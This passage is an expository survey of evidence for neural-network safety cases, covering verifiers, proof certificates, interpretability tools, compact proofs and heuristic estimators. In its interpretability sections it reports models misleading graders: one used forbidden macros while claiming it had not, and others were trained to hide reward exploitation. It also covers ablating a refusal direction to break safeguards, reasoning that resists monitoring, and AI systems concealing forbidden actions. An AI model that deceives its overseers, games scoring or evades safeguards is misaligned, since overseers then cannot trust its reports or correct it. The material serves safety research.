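Text has the same difficulty. For the sentence classifier, researchers reworded each sentence in several ways, converted every version into 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box that contained them all. α,β-CROWN proved the property for 433 boxes and found counterexamples in 647. A counterexample may be a point that matches no sentence, and the box may leave out a natural rewording that nobody thought of.

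These local proofs could replace the random samples in the method that divides inputs into small cells, but real street images would probably almost never fall in a proven cell.

### Trusting a proof that only a machine can check

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, except in borderline cases where rounding decides the result. A claimed proof is harder to check. The competition requires only a one-word answer, which may rest on millions of cases, too many for a person to read. Anyone who relies on that answer has to trust the verifier's code and any optimisation software it calls. According to Szász and colleagues, Zombori and colleagues showed in 2021 that numerical errors in such software can lead a verifier to accept a network with a planted fault.

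A proof certificate reduces this trust. The verifier writes out its reasoning in enough detail for a separate, much simpler program to check each step. For the small example above, a certificate could assume that *y* is more than 0.6 and list two cases:

- If *x* is at most 0.5, then *y* = *x*, so *x* would have to be more than 0.6, which is impossible.
- If *x* is more than 0.5, then *y* = 0.5, which is not more than 0.6.

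The checker confirms that the cases cover every *x* from 0 to 1 and that the arithmetic in each is right. Its result does not depend on how the verifier found the split, or on whether the verifier has bugs elsewhere. The checker does no searching, so it can be short enough for people to read or verify formally. Gonthier's proof of the four-colour theorem relies on a small checker in the same way.

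A proof with a million cases needs a certificate with about a million entries, so the exponential growth that slows the verifier can also make its certificate very long. In 2022, Omri Isac and colleagues published a verifier that produces proofs, and others have extended the idea. The competition does not yet require proofs, and Ladner and colleagues call requiring them a longer-term goal. That goal seems more urgent now that an AI agent can write a verifier that comes second in the competition, because a certificate can be checked in the same way whoever wrote the verifier.

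In Murray's work, AI systems helped develop the mathematics and wrote formal proofs of it, and the proof assistant Rocq checked every step. This left Murray to audit the definitions, the assumptions and the statements of the main theorems. However, nobody has formally verified the program that issues the robustness certificates, which is about 2,000 lines of Python. Murray tested its exact-arithmetic part against an earlier verified program and got the same results on three networks.

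Even a perfect certificate proves only the statement in the file. People still have to confirm that the statement applies to the car. Engineers can compare files to check that the proof covers the weights installed in the car, and they can control how the software runs so that the car's computer matches the assumed arithmetic. They also need to confirm that the set of inputs includes the encounters they care about, but for a pedestrian detector, nobody yet has a comparable way to do this.

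## Explanations of a network's internal workings as evidence

Proofs cover too few of the images that a pedestrian detector will receive, and a test record supports predictions only for conditions like those in the tests. A car maker might try to justify predictions for the remaining cases by finding out how the detector works. Philosophers disagree about whether such an explanation adds anything to a good test record.

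### Reliability without understanding

Durán and Formanek hold that people can rightly believe the result of a computation even if nobody can check all its steps. Their view, computational reliabilism, builds on the philosopher Alvin Goldman's 1979 theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that reliably produces true beliefs, whether or not the believer knows why the process works. They name four sources of reliability for a computer simulation: verification and validation, robustness analysis, a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge. They think much of the argument extends to other uses of computers, as long as suitable methods exist for establishing their reliability.

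The best argument for this view is that a stricter standard would rule out too much. Drivers can't explain how their visual system picks out a pedestrian at dusk, and examiners don't require them to. They get a licence by driving well in a test and keep it unless they later drive too badly. If that is enough for human drivers, it seems arbitrary to demand a full explanation of a network with a better record.

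But examiners have long experience of other human drivers, so they know roughly when people fail, such as when they are drunk, tired or dazzled. Nobody has that experience of a new detector. A reliabilist also has to say which process is reliable. The detector in an earlier example missed 1 pedestrian in 10,000 overall but 2% of those in low sun. A single run can be an example of both a reliable process, "the detector in city traffic", and an unreliable one, "the detector in low sun". Philosophers call this the generality problem, and a record can't solve it for a situation that nobody has thought to count separately.

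Critics of reliabilism want understanding because it supports predictions about cases the record doesn't cover, as Worden's short theory of the calculator does. The philosopher Kathleen Creel argued in 2020 that scientists need transparency partly to detect artefacts, results that come from the instrument or the data rather than the thing under study. A detector that had learned to respond to road markings instead of people would have this problem. Its record would be excellent wherever people and markings appear together, and nobody could tell from that record that it might fail on streets without markings.

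How much a network's opacity matters depends on how people use its output. Philosophers of science distinguish the context of discovery, where people look for ideas worth testing, from the context of justification, where they establish whether an idea is true. If engineers use an opaque network to search recordings for difficult encounters, and people then watch each clip, a wrong suggestion only wastes their time. In a moving car, nobody checks the detector's report before the car acts on it, so the report has to be reliable without that check.

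An explanation of how the detector works can suggest tests or directly support a safety claim. Even a wrong guess is useful if it prompts a test that engineers would not otherwise have run. To support a safety claim directly, an explanation has to be faithful, meaning that it describes the computation the network really performs.

### From a plausible story to evidence

Suppose engineers find a feature inside the detector, meaning a pattern of activity across many neurons, that is strong whenever there are painted lines on the road near a person. Almost every street in the test recordings has such lines. The engineers propose that the detector adds this feature to its evidence of a body:

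score = *b* + 0.8*r* − 1

Here *b* is the strength of the body signal and *r*, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the road-marking feature. The detector reports a pedestrian if the score is above zero. In this example, a typical body signal is 1.5 in daylight and 0.6 at dusk.

| Encounter | Body signal | Marking feature | Score | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight, marked street | 1.5 | 1 | 1.3 | Reported |
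| Daylight, unmarked street | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | Reported |
| Dusk, marked street | 0.6 | 1 | 0.4 | Reported |
| Dusk, unmarked street | 0.6 | 0 | −0.4 | Missed |

The formula predicts that the detector will miss people who cross at dusk on a freshly resurfaced street, before anyone has repainted the lines. If 1 encounter in 20,000 is like this, a random test of 30,000 encounters has a 22% chance of containing none. The detector could miss all of these people and still meet its overall requirement, because they would add only half a miss per 10,000 encounters.

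The formula is so far only plausible, so the engineers test it by altering the feature inside the network and checking whether the detector's behaviour changes as predicted. They take 500 recorded dusk encounters on marked streets, all of which the detector handled correctly, and set *r* to zero without changing the images. The formula predicts a miss in the 400 encounters where the body signal is below 1, and no change in the other 100.

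Suppose the detector now misses 360 of the 400 and 10 of the 100, so the formula was right in 450 of the 500 cases. The engineers also switch off a randomly chosen feature of similar strength, which causes only 15 misses, so general damage to the network does not explain the result. They then take the car to an unmarked test track at dusk and drive it towards a dummy 200 times. If the detector misses the dummy 150 times, the maker has found a serious fault and could convince even a regulator who rejected every claim about internal features.

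The engineers would have found it harder to draw a conclusion if setting *r* to zero had changed nothing. They might infer that the detector ignores road markings, but other parts of a network can compensate when one part is switched off. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) call this self-repair and give it as one reason why such interventions don't yield clean information. The markings might also affect the detector through another feature that the engineers have not found.

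Researchers have confirmed some simple explanations of language models by intervening on the models' internal activity. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a claim that a model's refusals of harmful requests depend on a single direction in that activity. If the claim is true, removing the direction should make the model comply, and researchers have broken models' safeguards by removing it.

The engineers still have to measure what their formula leaves out. Suppose the formula and the detector agree on whether to report the pedestrian in 99.9% of encounters, which would be unusually good for an explanation of a neural network. That still leaves 10 encounters in 10,000 unexplained. The requirement allows fewer than 1 miss in 10,000, so those 10 encounters could contain enough misses to violate it.

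The safety case must also justify the kind of explanation the maker chose. *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning in Safety-Critical Systems* (Ward and Habli, 2020) provides a reusable structure for this argument. To support the claim that a system is interpretable enough for its context, the maker argues that the right method presents the right kind of explanation to the right audience, at the right time and in the right setting. An explanation that suits one audience may be useless to another. An engineer deciding whether to release the detector has weeks to study its features, a crash investigator needs a record of one particular second, and a person in the driving seat has no time to read anything.

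### Attribution maps, probes and circuits

Researchers have several kinds of tool for finding explanations.

| Tool | What it produces | Example for a driving system |
|---|---|---|
| Input-attribution map | A score for how much each part of the input affected the output | A heat map over one camera frame |
| Probe | An estimate of whether a chosen property is present in the internal activity | "Road markings: 98%" |
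| Circuit tracing | The chain of internal features that led to an output | Stripes, then road surface, then "pedestrian" |
| Text translation | A description in words of the internal activity at one point | "A street at dusk, with someone about to cross" |

A simple attribution map shows how much the output would change if each input changed slightly. When the toy detector has an outline of 0.6 and glare of 0.5, raising the outline by 0.01 raises the output by 0.03, and raising the glare by 0.01 lowers it by 0.015. This correctly shows that the outline helps and the glare hurts. But with a faint outline of 0.2 and glare of 0.9, the first neuron gives zero, and small changes to either input have no effect. The map gives both inputs a score of zero, although together they caused the miss.

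Attribution worked well in a 2021 study of mathematical knots by Alex Davies and colleagues. They trained a network to predict a knot's signature, an algebraic property, from measurements of its geometry. The network was right about 78% of the time, and attribution picked out three measurements as the most important. The mathematicians used these to form a conjecture, found counterexamples to it, and then proved a revised version. The proof does not depend on the network, so attribution only had to suggest where to look. Each input also had a mathematical meaning, whereas a single pixel has almost none. A heat map that highlights the area around a person's feet on a crossing doesn't show whether the detector is responding to the shoes or the stripes.

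A probe is a small classifier that engineers train on a network's internal activity. They might label 1,000 frames by whether road markings are visible, record the network's activity for each frame, and fit weights that separate the two groups. If the probe classifies 98% of new frames correctly, the activity contains information about markings. The detector may not use that information, so the engineers would still need to alter the activity and check whether the detector's output changes. A probe can also detect only what it was trained to detect, and its output is usually a number or a single word. *LatentQA* describes a more flexible alternative, a language model trained to answer open-ended questions about another model's activity.

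A Google DeepMind team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity down into a few features from a long learned list. People can often name these features, so the team predicted that a probe using a few of them would work better on unfamiliar data. Nanda and colleagues report that this prediction was mostly false. This matters for safety cases because they need explanations mainly for unfamiliar data, and an explanation that people find easy to read does not necessarily extrapolate any better.

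Simple methods have had some practical success. Nanda and colleagues describe how Anthropic's researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's recognition that it was being tested. They derived a direction from its activity on two contrasting prompts and subtracted that direction from the model's activity. The rate of misaligned behaviour in a set of tests then rose from 0% to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this method. As with Claude Mythos Preview, side effects may account for part of the increase.

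Circuit tracing tries to recover the steps between a network's input and output. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, gives the example of a language model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, which together with "capital" activates "Austin". He also describes an earlier finding in image networks, where a car detector responded when wheel detectors were active below the car's body. In a pedestrian detector, a similar circuit linking legs, torso and head would be encouraging.

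Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, used circuit tracing to investigate a wrong report. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer is 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention that the tool had returned something else. The circuit showed that the model had computed an answer ending in 91 while reading the question. This answer influenced the report more than the tool's output did.

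The explanation could be tested further with a sum too hard for the model to do without the tool. If the explanation is right, the model should report the tool's number. However, a single transcript is not enough to estimate how often the method succeeds. Circuits also take a lot of work to find. In 2025, Amodei wrote that he expected a model to contain millions of them and that researchers had found only a small number by hand.

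### Translating internal activity into text

The easiest tools to use turn internal activity into sentences. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built theirs from two copies of the language model they wanted to study. One copy receives the activity from a single point in the model and writes a description of it. The other receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activity. Training rewards the pair for a close match, which the researchers measure as

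share explained = 1 − (average squared error / variance of the activity)

A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average activity, and a score of 1 means it is perfect. The trained pairs scored between 0.6 and 0.8. The part they fail to reconstruct may be important, because a small difference in activity can determine an output.

The reward doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable, so the two copies could have developed a private code, such as one that stored information in the order of the sentences. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for such a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

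The researchers also tested whether the descriptions relate to what the model does next. When Claude Opus 4.6 completes a couplet about someone grabbing a carrot, it tends to use "rabbit" as the rhyme, and the description of its activity at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description, along with related words, and rebuilt the activity from both versions. They then added the difference between the two to the model's real activity. The edit worked only about half the time, and the new rhyme was then usually "mouse" or "house". When they replaced the activity outright with the version rebuilt from the edited text, the rhyme didn't change.

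In another experiment, the model's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and a user asked for an odd one. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered the model's activity to match, it gave more odd numbers than when they steered in a random direction. This is stronger evidence than the poem experiment, because the edit did not contain the answer. But the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

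The descriptions also contain many false statements. A description of activity from a text about Korean history might name a source that is not in the text. Claims about the general theme are right more often than claims about details, and a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at several neighbouring points. These checks work for claims about the text, which anyone can compare with the original, but they give only indirect support to claims about the model's reasoning, which a safety case would use.

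The tool has been most convincing as a source of hypotheses to check. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, and even before anything in the question suggested it. This led the researchers to suspect that some training examples paired a translated question with an untranslated answer. They searched the training data and found such examples, so accepting the diagnosis no longer required trusting the descriptions.

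Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also ran an auditing game, in which an AI auditor had to find the common cause of a model's dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. Other researchers had trained the model, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, to exploit supposed flaws in how its answers were scored and to hide that it was doing so. With the text tool but no access to the model's training data, the auditor succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts, according to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). Without the text tool, it succeeded in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools.

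The result shows that the tool can reveal something that testing alone usually missed. But an audit that found nothing would be weak evidence, since more than five audits in six failed to find a cause that was there. Success also depended on which layer's activity the tool read. A version that read a later layer often identified individual habits, but its output did not mention the scoring flaws.

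The tool takes a lot of computation to run, because it writes about 500 tokens for each point it describes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every point in a transcript of more than about 10,000 tokens. The tool would also be far too slow for a detector that must respond within a fraction of a second. A detector without a language component would need a different translator.

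### A model's written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This is the easiest explanation to obtain, and people can read it without special tools. But it is part of the model's output, so it may not match the computation that produced the answer.

Suppose that during training a developer penalises a model for taking shortcuts and accidentally applies the penalty to its written reasoning too. Before the penalty, the model takes shortcuts in 100 of 1,000 tasks and mentions 90 of them in its reasoning. Afterwards it still takes 100 but mentions only 40. Anyone who read only the reasoning would wrongly conclude that shortcuts had fallen by more than half.

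Written reasoning may still be informative, but how informative could depend on how the developer trained the model. A safety case that relies on it would need to measure how often the written reasoning discloses a shortcut the model took, by testing the version in use on tasks where the assessor knows whether it took one.

The text-translation tool has found a real case in which a model left something out of its written output. The instructions for one of Claude Mythos Preview's training tasks prohibited macros, which are small automated routines. The model used one anyway and added a line to its program stating that it had not. The tool's translation of the model's internal activity described this line as a way to mislead whoever graded the task, but the model's written output contained no such description.

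The written reasoning of newer models may reveal less about how they reach their answers. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns more generally in its *Technical primer* (2026) that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops.

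The same question arises for a car that uses Alpamayo, which writes a short rationale before it plans a path. Engineers could replace "slow down for the pedestrian" with "the road is clear", keep the images the same, and see whether the path changes. If the path stays the same, a wrong rationale would do no harm, but even a correct rationale would not be evidence of why the car slowed down.

### Amodei and Nanda on how far interpretability can go

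Amodei thinks interpretability could eventually work like a medical scan for AI. A developer would examine a finished model for a tendency to deceive or seek power, or for weaknesses in its safeguards, then fix the problem and scan again. In 2025 he bet that this would be possible within five to ten years. He also said Anthropic's goal was that by 2027 "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems".

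Amodei argues mainly that behaviour is poor evidence about a system that may deceive. He compares relying on it to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. He also points to an exercise in which one team planted a flaw in a model and several others tried to find it. Multiple teams succeeded, some making good use of interpretability tools. He argues that the field has advanced quickly, citing the more than 30 million features researchers had found in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. But he estimates that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, so 30 million would be at most 3% of the total.

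Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team, once shared the most ambitious version of this hope. According to the podcaster Robert Wiblin, he now thinks it is probably dead. *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* quotes him as saying he does not "see a realistic world" in which researchers understand enough to give robust guarantees. He still expects the tools to be useful for safety.

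Nanda's objection is mostly about the difficulty of proving a negative. Researchers who find a circuit for deception have learned something definite, but those who find none may have missed it. It is unclear whether they would have to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model to be convinced that it has no such circuit. One reply is that if the part they understand does the job well enough alone, they could run only that part, and nothing hidden in the rest could cause harm. Nanda accepts this in principle but doubts that it is practical. The features that researchers have named may not represent quite what they think, and many small pieces that each make sense may combine in unexpected ways.

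A calculation shows how much reliability a scan would need. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a certain serious flaw. A scan that finds 90% of such flaws, and never raises a false alarm, comes back clean. The chance of a flaw falls to

0.2 × 0.1 / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) = 2.4%

This result would be valuable and would fit Amodei's goal of detecting most problems. If the scan found only 15% of flaws, roughly the best rate in the auditing game, a clean scan would lower the chance of a flaw only from 20% to 17.5%.

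To get the chance down to 0.1%, the scan would have to find 99.6% of flaws. To demonstrate that rate at 95% confidence, it would have to catch about 750 planted flaws without a miss, by the rule of three, and the planted flaws would have to resemble those that arise by accident. Both men could therefore be right, since scans could find most problems within a few years and still fall well short of what a safety case needs to rule a problem out. Amodei's comparison with medicine fits this reading, because doctors rarely treat one clear scan as proof of health.

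### Two teams give up on complete explanation

The Google DeepMind team announced in December 2025 that it had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. Nanda and colleagues were disappointed with their own and others' progress. Networks represent many concepts in overlapping patterns, sometimes spread over several layers. Sparse autoencoders leave out part of a network's activity, and there is no sign that this error will disappear. Newer models also use tools and work through long chains of steps, so there is far more to explain than a single forward pass.

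The team used to judge sparse autoencoders by how accurately they rebuilt internal activity, but nobody knew how much error was acceptable for any purpose. It now prefers to measure progress on tasks with a clear outcome, such as finding a hidden goal that other researchers have planted, or predicting which small change to a prompt will stop a model from deceiving. These tasks also suit safety cases better, because an assessor can check whether a prediction came true without judging whether the explanation is elegant.

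Nanda and colleagues say their tools can uncover unexpected things inside models, help show what a model learned in its final stages of training, and help explain why models deceive or resist being shut down. They do not rule out that fully explaining a model could work with more time and investment. A reader of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that demanding a practical payoff within ten years steers people away from major discoveries, since neither Newton nor Darwin could have said in advance what their work would be useful for. That may be a good reason to keep funding the research, but a car maker preparing a safety case now can't use discoveries that haven't been made yet as evidence.

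Anthropic's team described a similar change on 3 December 2026. It had long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, but now concentrates on work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey gives two practical reasons. The first is that reading a model's written reasoning may become less effective, so developers need ways to monitor its internal activity directly. The second is that AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and someone has to investigate why. Anthropic had already used its text-translation tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before release, though it tries to confirm the tool's findings by other methods before fully trusting them.

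Some researchers are more optimistic that networks can be explained completely. The interpretability company Goodfire argued in 2026 that individual neurons in language models are easier to understand than most people had assumed. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) summarises Goodfire's evidence that most neurons appear to have a single identifiable role and that automatically written explanations can predict when a neuron will be active. Removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations increased the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Nobody outside the leading companies knows whether this holds for their unpublished designs. The 2.9% is also an average, and the removed activity could matter most in the rare situations that a safety case has to cover.

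## Turning an explanation into a numerical bound or estimate

Even a faithful explanation of the pedestrian detector does not by itself give a miss rate. A few lines of algebra were enough to calculate the toy detector's miss rate, and researchers have tried two ways of doing something similar for larger networks. A compact proof uses knowledge of the mechanism to guarantee that the network is right on at least a certain share of inputs. A mechanistic estimate is a best guess calculated from the weights, without a guarantee.

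### Proofs about the largest of four numbers

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 one-layer transformers, each from a different random starting point, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. These networks are small enough to check on every possible input, and their average accuracy was 99.92%.

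The network pays about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as it would to a number one smaller, then copies each number in proportion to the attention it gets. For the sequence 10, 5, 12, 9, about 90% of the attention goes to 12, so the network outputs 12. The order of the numbers has little effect on the output, and neither does the direct path that carries the last number to the output without going through attention.

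The brute-force proof runs the network on all 16.8 million sequences and counts the right answers, without using any explanation of how the network works. This takes about 140 trillion operations. Each extra number in a sequence would multiply the number of possible sequences by 64.

A much shorter proof uses the fact that attention produces a weighted average. For example, if the network is right about the sequences 50, 12, 12, 40 and 50, 30, 30, 40, it must also be right about 50, 12, 30, 40. The proof therefore has to check only sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. It assumes the worst-case order, and it calculates each part of the network once and reuses the results. This reduces the computation by a factor of about four million, and the average guaranteed accuracy is 95.3%.

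Gross and colleagues shortened the proof further by using the fact that attention rises with a number's size, whatever the last number is. They could then treat all numbers well below the largest as a single case, represented by the most harmful of them. They also calculated the worst effect of the direct path once, instead of for every pair of largest and last numbers.

Such worst-case assumptions can combine values that never occur together. Suppose the right answer's lead over its rivals is the sum of two parts. When the largest number is 20, the first part is 0 and the second averages 10. When it is 21, the first part is 10 and the second averages 0. In both cases, the second part varies by up to 1 either way, so the lead is never below 9. Adding the minimum of each part gives 0 − 1 = −1, which doesn't prove that the right answer wins. Moving the second part's average for each largest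 number into the first part before taking the minimums gives 10 − 1 = 9. This change doubled the average guarantee of one short proof.

| Proof | Approximate operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| At most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Small numbers treated as one case, without the averaging trick | 2 million | 34.9% |
| The same, with the averaging trick | 2 million | 70.2% |
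| The same, with attention and the direct path also simplified | 2 million | 61.0% |

Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies and tested the approach on another 604 networks with sequences of other lengths. Shorter proofs generally gave weaker guarantees. Among proofs of similar length, guarantees tended to be stronger for networks that fitted the explanation more closely, so the strength of a guarantee is some measure of how faithful the explanation is.

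Even the better guarantees are weak for a safety case, though. The networks make about 8 errors in 10,000, but the proof with a 95.3% guarantee cannot rule out 469, and the pedestrian detector has to make fewer than 1 in 10,000.

### How small unexplained errors compound

The table of numbers that controls attention in these networks has one main pattern, which reflects the size of each number and is about 600 times as strong as the next. The rest is small and looks like noise.

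That table is the product of four matrices. If we keep only the main pattern of each matrix and assume the worst about how the four remainders combine, the limit on the error is orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the guarantee becomes worthless. Multiplying out the matrices avoids this problem but requires the work that the explanation was supposed to save. The choice of error limit also matters. When Gross and colleagues simplified the direct path and used a standard limit on the remainder, the proof covered only about 57 of the 16.8 million sequences. With a limit better suited to the task, it covered 63% of them.

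The gap between the worst-case error and the typical error grows with the number of layers. Suppose each layer can at most double the error it receives and adds a new error of 0.01. After ten layers, the worst-case error is 10.23. If the layers do not amplify errors and the errors are independent, the typical total is only about 0.03. A real network may be much closer to the second case, but a proof has to cover the first unless someone can show why the errors don't build up that way. Gross and colleagues suspect that often no short explanation exists.

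### Later compact proofs

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), Wu, Jaburi and colleagues studied networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Neither of the two different explanations already published for such networks had led to a useful guarantee. The team found more structure in the networks and used it to build a proof that took 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. The proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 networks, but gave no guarantee for about half.

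Many of the networks without a guarantee turned out, on inspection, not to work as the explanation claimed. The proof program gives a valid guarantee whatever explanation it receives, so a wrong explanation produces a weak guarantee rather than a false one, which is valuable for a safety case. But a weak guarantee doesn't show that the explanation is wrong, because the proof may have made needlessly pessimistic assumptions.

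Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, examined networks that add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59. They found that the middle layer approximates an integral by adding up the areas of rectangles, one per neuron. The error of such a sum has a standard mathematical bound, so they could bound the layer's output without trying every pair of numbers.

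In all this work, people had to write the proof by hand for each kind of network. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) described getting informative guarantees for much larger models as an open problem. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tries to automate the procedure with a crosscoder, a tool that breaks the activity of many layers into one shared list of features. The main test used a language model with 33 million weights that writes simple stories.

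The method bounds the error layer by layer, as in the doubling example. Much of the error added at each layer arises because several features affect the same neuron, but the proof counts only the strongest. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature supplies about 30% of the total effect on a neuron. Penalising the others during training raised this to 60%, and the crosscoder still reproduced the model's activity almost as well. The resulting guarantees are informative for a single layer of neurons but not for the whole model.

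### Presuming independence

People often make good estimates of things they can't prove. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) describes a rule behind many such estimates, which is to treat two quantities as unrelated until there is a reason to think otherwise. Under this rule, we estimate the chance that two events both happen by multiplying their separate chances.

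They apply the rule to a small logic circuit with three random input bits. A circuit that gives the same numbers as theirs has inputs *a*, *b* and *c*, each equally likely to be 0 or 1.

- The first gate gives 1 if *a* and *c* differ and at least one of *a* and *b* is 1. The estimated chance is 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8.
- The second gate gives 1 if *a* and *c* differ and at least one of *b* and *c* is 1. The estimated chance is again 3/8.
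- The circuit outputs 1 if exactly one of the two gates gives 1. The estimated chance is 3/8 × 5/8 + 5/8 × 3/8 = 30/64, or about 0.47.

The true chance of a 1 is 0.25, because two of the eight inputs produce a 1. The estimate is too high because both gates depend on whether *a* and *c* differ, and both use *b*, so their outputs match more often than those of unrelated gates would. Allowing for the shared dependence on *a* and *c* changes the estimate to 0.19, and also allowing for the shared use of *b* gives exactly 0.25.

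An estimate that looks almost certain can also be wrong because it misses a connection. If we presume that whether n is prime is independent of whether n + 1 is prime, we can conclude that there are infinitely many pairs of consecutive numbers that are both prime. The only such pair is 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even and 2 is the only even prime.

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) compares an ideal estimator of this kind with a program that checks proofs. A proof checker accepts or rejects a proof, while the estimator always gives a best guess and revises it when it receives another argument. For example, with no information about a sum of twenty decimal digits, the estimator should guess 90, since the average digit is 4.5. If it is then told that one of the digits is 5, it should guess 90.5.

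Estimates are attractive for safety because they can cover very rare events. *Competing with sampling*, from the Alignment Research Center, the non-profit behind much of this work, describes a catastrophe that needs three conditions, each with a chance of 1 in a million. If the conditions are independent, multiplying gives a chance of 1 in 10^18, and about 3 million samples are enough to estimate the three chances. But if the conditions always occur together, the true chance is 1 in a million, a trillion times higher. A car maker that multiplied the miss rates of two cameras would similarly underestimate the risk if low sun blinded both.

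### Carrying averages through the layers

To apply this to a neural network, a program starts with a description of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes that description. The simplest description gives the average and the variance, or spread, of each neuron's value. A fuller one adds covariances, which measure how strongly the values of two neurons rise and fall together.

Suppose an input *x* follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Two neurons both compute relu(*x*), and a third computes relu(2 × the first − the second). The first two are always equal, so the third also gives relu(*x*), and its true mean is 0.40. The program uses only its description of the neurons' values and does not compare the neurons directly.

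Each of the first two neurons has an average of 0.40 and a variance of 0.34. If the program assumes they are independent, the input to the third neuron has an average of 0.40 and a variance of 4 × 0.34 + 0.34 = 1.70. Treating that input as if it followed a bell curve gives an estimate of 0.74 for the third neuron's average. If the program also tracks the covariance, the variance falls to the correct 0.34 and the estimate falls to 0.48. The remaining error arises because a bell curve includes negative values, but the third neuron's input is never negative.

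Quantities called higher cumulants correct for such differences in shape. The third-order cumulant measures lopsidedness, and higher-order ones describe finer departures from a bell curve. Some describe groups of neurons together, so the number of cumulants grows rapidly with the order. Tracking more of them improves accuracy in wide networks but takes more computation.

### Wide random networks

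In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) showed that estimating a particular network's average output from its weights, without running any inputs through it, can be more efficient than sampling. They studied plain layered networks with random weights and inputs drawn from a bell curve.

Let *n* be the number of neurons in each layer and *ε*² the average squared error that the user will accept. Sampling needs about 1/*ε*² runs of about *n*² operations each. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues proved that their best method needs about *n*/*ε*² operations in total, so it is faster than sampling by a factor proportional to *n*. The theorem applies to networks with a fixed number of layers, smooth polynomial functions in place of relu, and a sufficiently small *ε*.

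In experiments with ReLU networks of 256 neurons per layer, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight, they did worse than sampling when they tracked cumulants up to the fourth order. These comparisons count arithmetic operations rather than running time, most of which the current software spends on minor steps.

The results for rare events matter most for safety. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues estimated how often a neuron's value would exceed a high threshold in 205 random networks. Their method used about as much computation as 5,695 sampled runs. With that many runs, sampling is worse than guessing zero for anything rarer than 1 in 5,695. The method's typical error was under 30% for events 100 times rarer than that (about 1 in 570,000), and it beat every alternative they tried until the events were nearly 10,000 times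 rarer.

However, these networks are untrained. Neurons in a wide random network are only weakly related, so a description can leave out most of the relationships between them and still be accurate. Training strengthens these relationships. In a pedestrian detector, the neurons that respond to legs, torso and head should be active at the same time, and whether the detector misses someone could depend on those relationships.

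Wu, Lecomte and colleagues trained a small network to imitate a random one, using an estimate of its error instead of sampled examples. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, possibly because the estimates get worse as training makes the network less random. They suggest splitting a trained network's weights into a structured part and a random part, but have not yet worked out how.

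### Small language models

In 2025, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tested methods for estimating how often a small trained language model would choose a particular unlikely next token when its prompts came from a precisely defined distribution. One method runs the model on ordinary prompts, fits a distribution to its output scores and uses the tail of that fitted distribution to estimate the probability of the rare token. Another searches for prompts that produce the token and corrects the estimate for having deliberately sought them, as importance sampling does with simulated encounters.

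In this test on trained models, both methods beat plain sampling, but searching for failures worked better than extrapolating from the model's usual activity. The team then moved to random networks because they are easier to analyse, according to Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation*.

### Can a mechanistic method always match sampling?

The Alignment Research Center conjectures that every network design has an estimator that, given a suitable explanation of the network's weights, is at least as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computation. Under this conjecture, called the matching sampling principle, such an explanation exists for every setting of the weights and is not much longer than the weights themselves.

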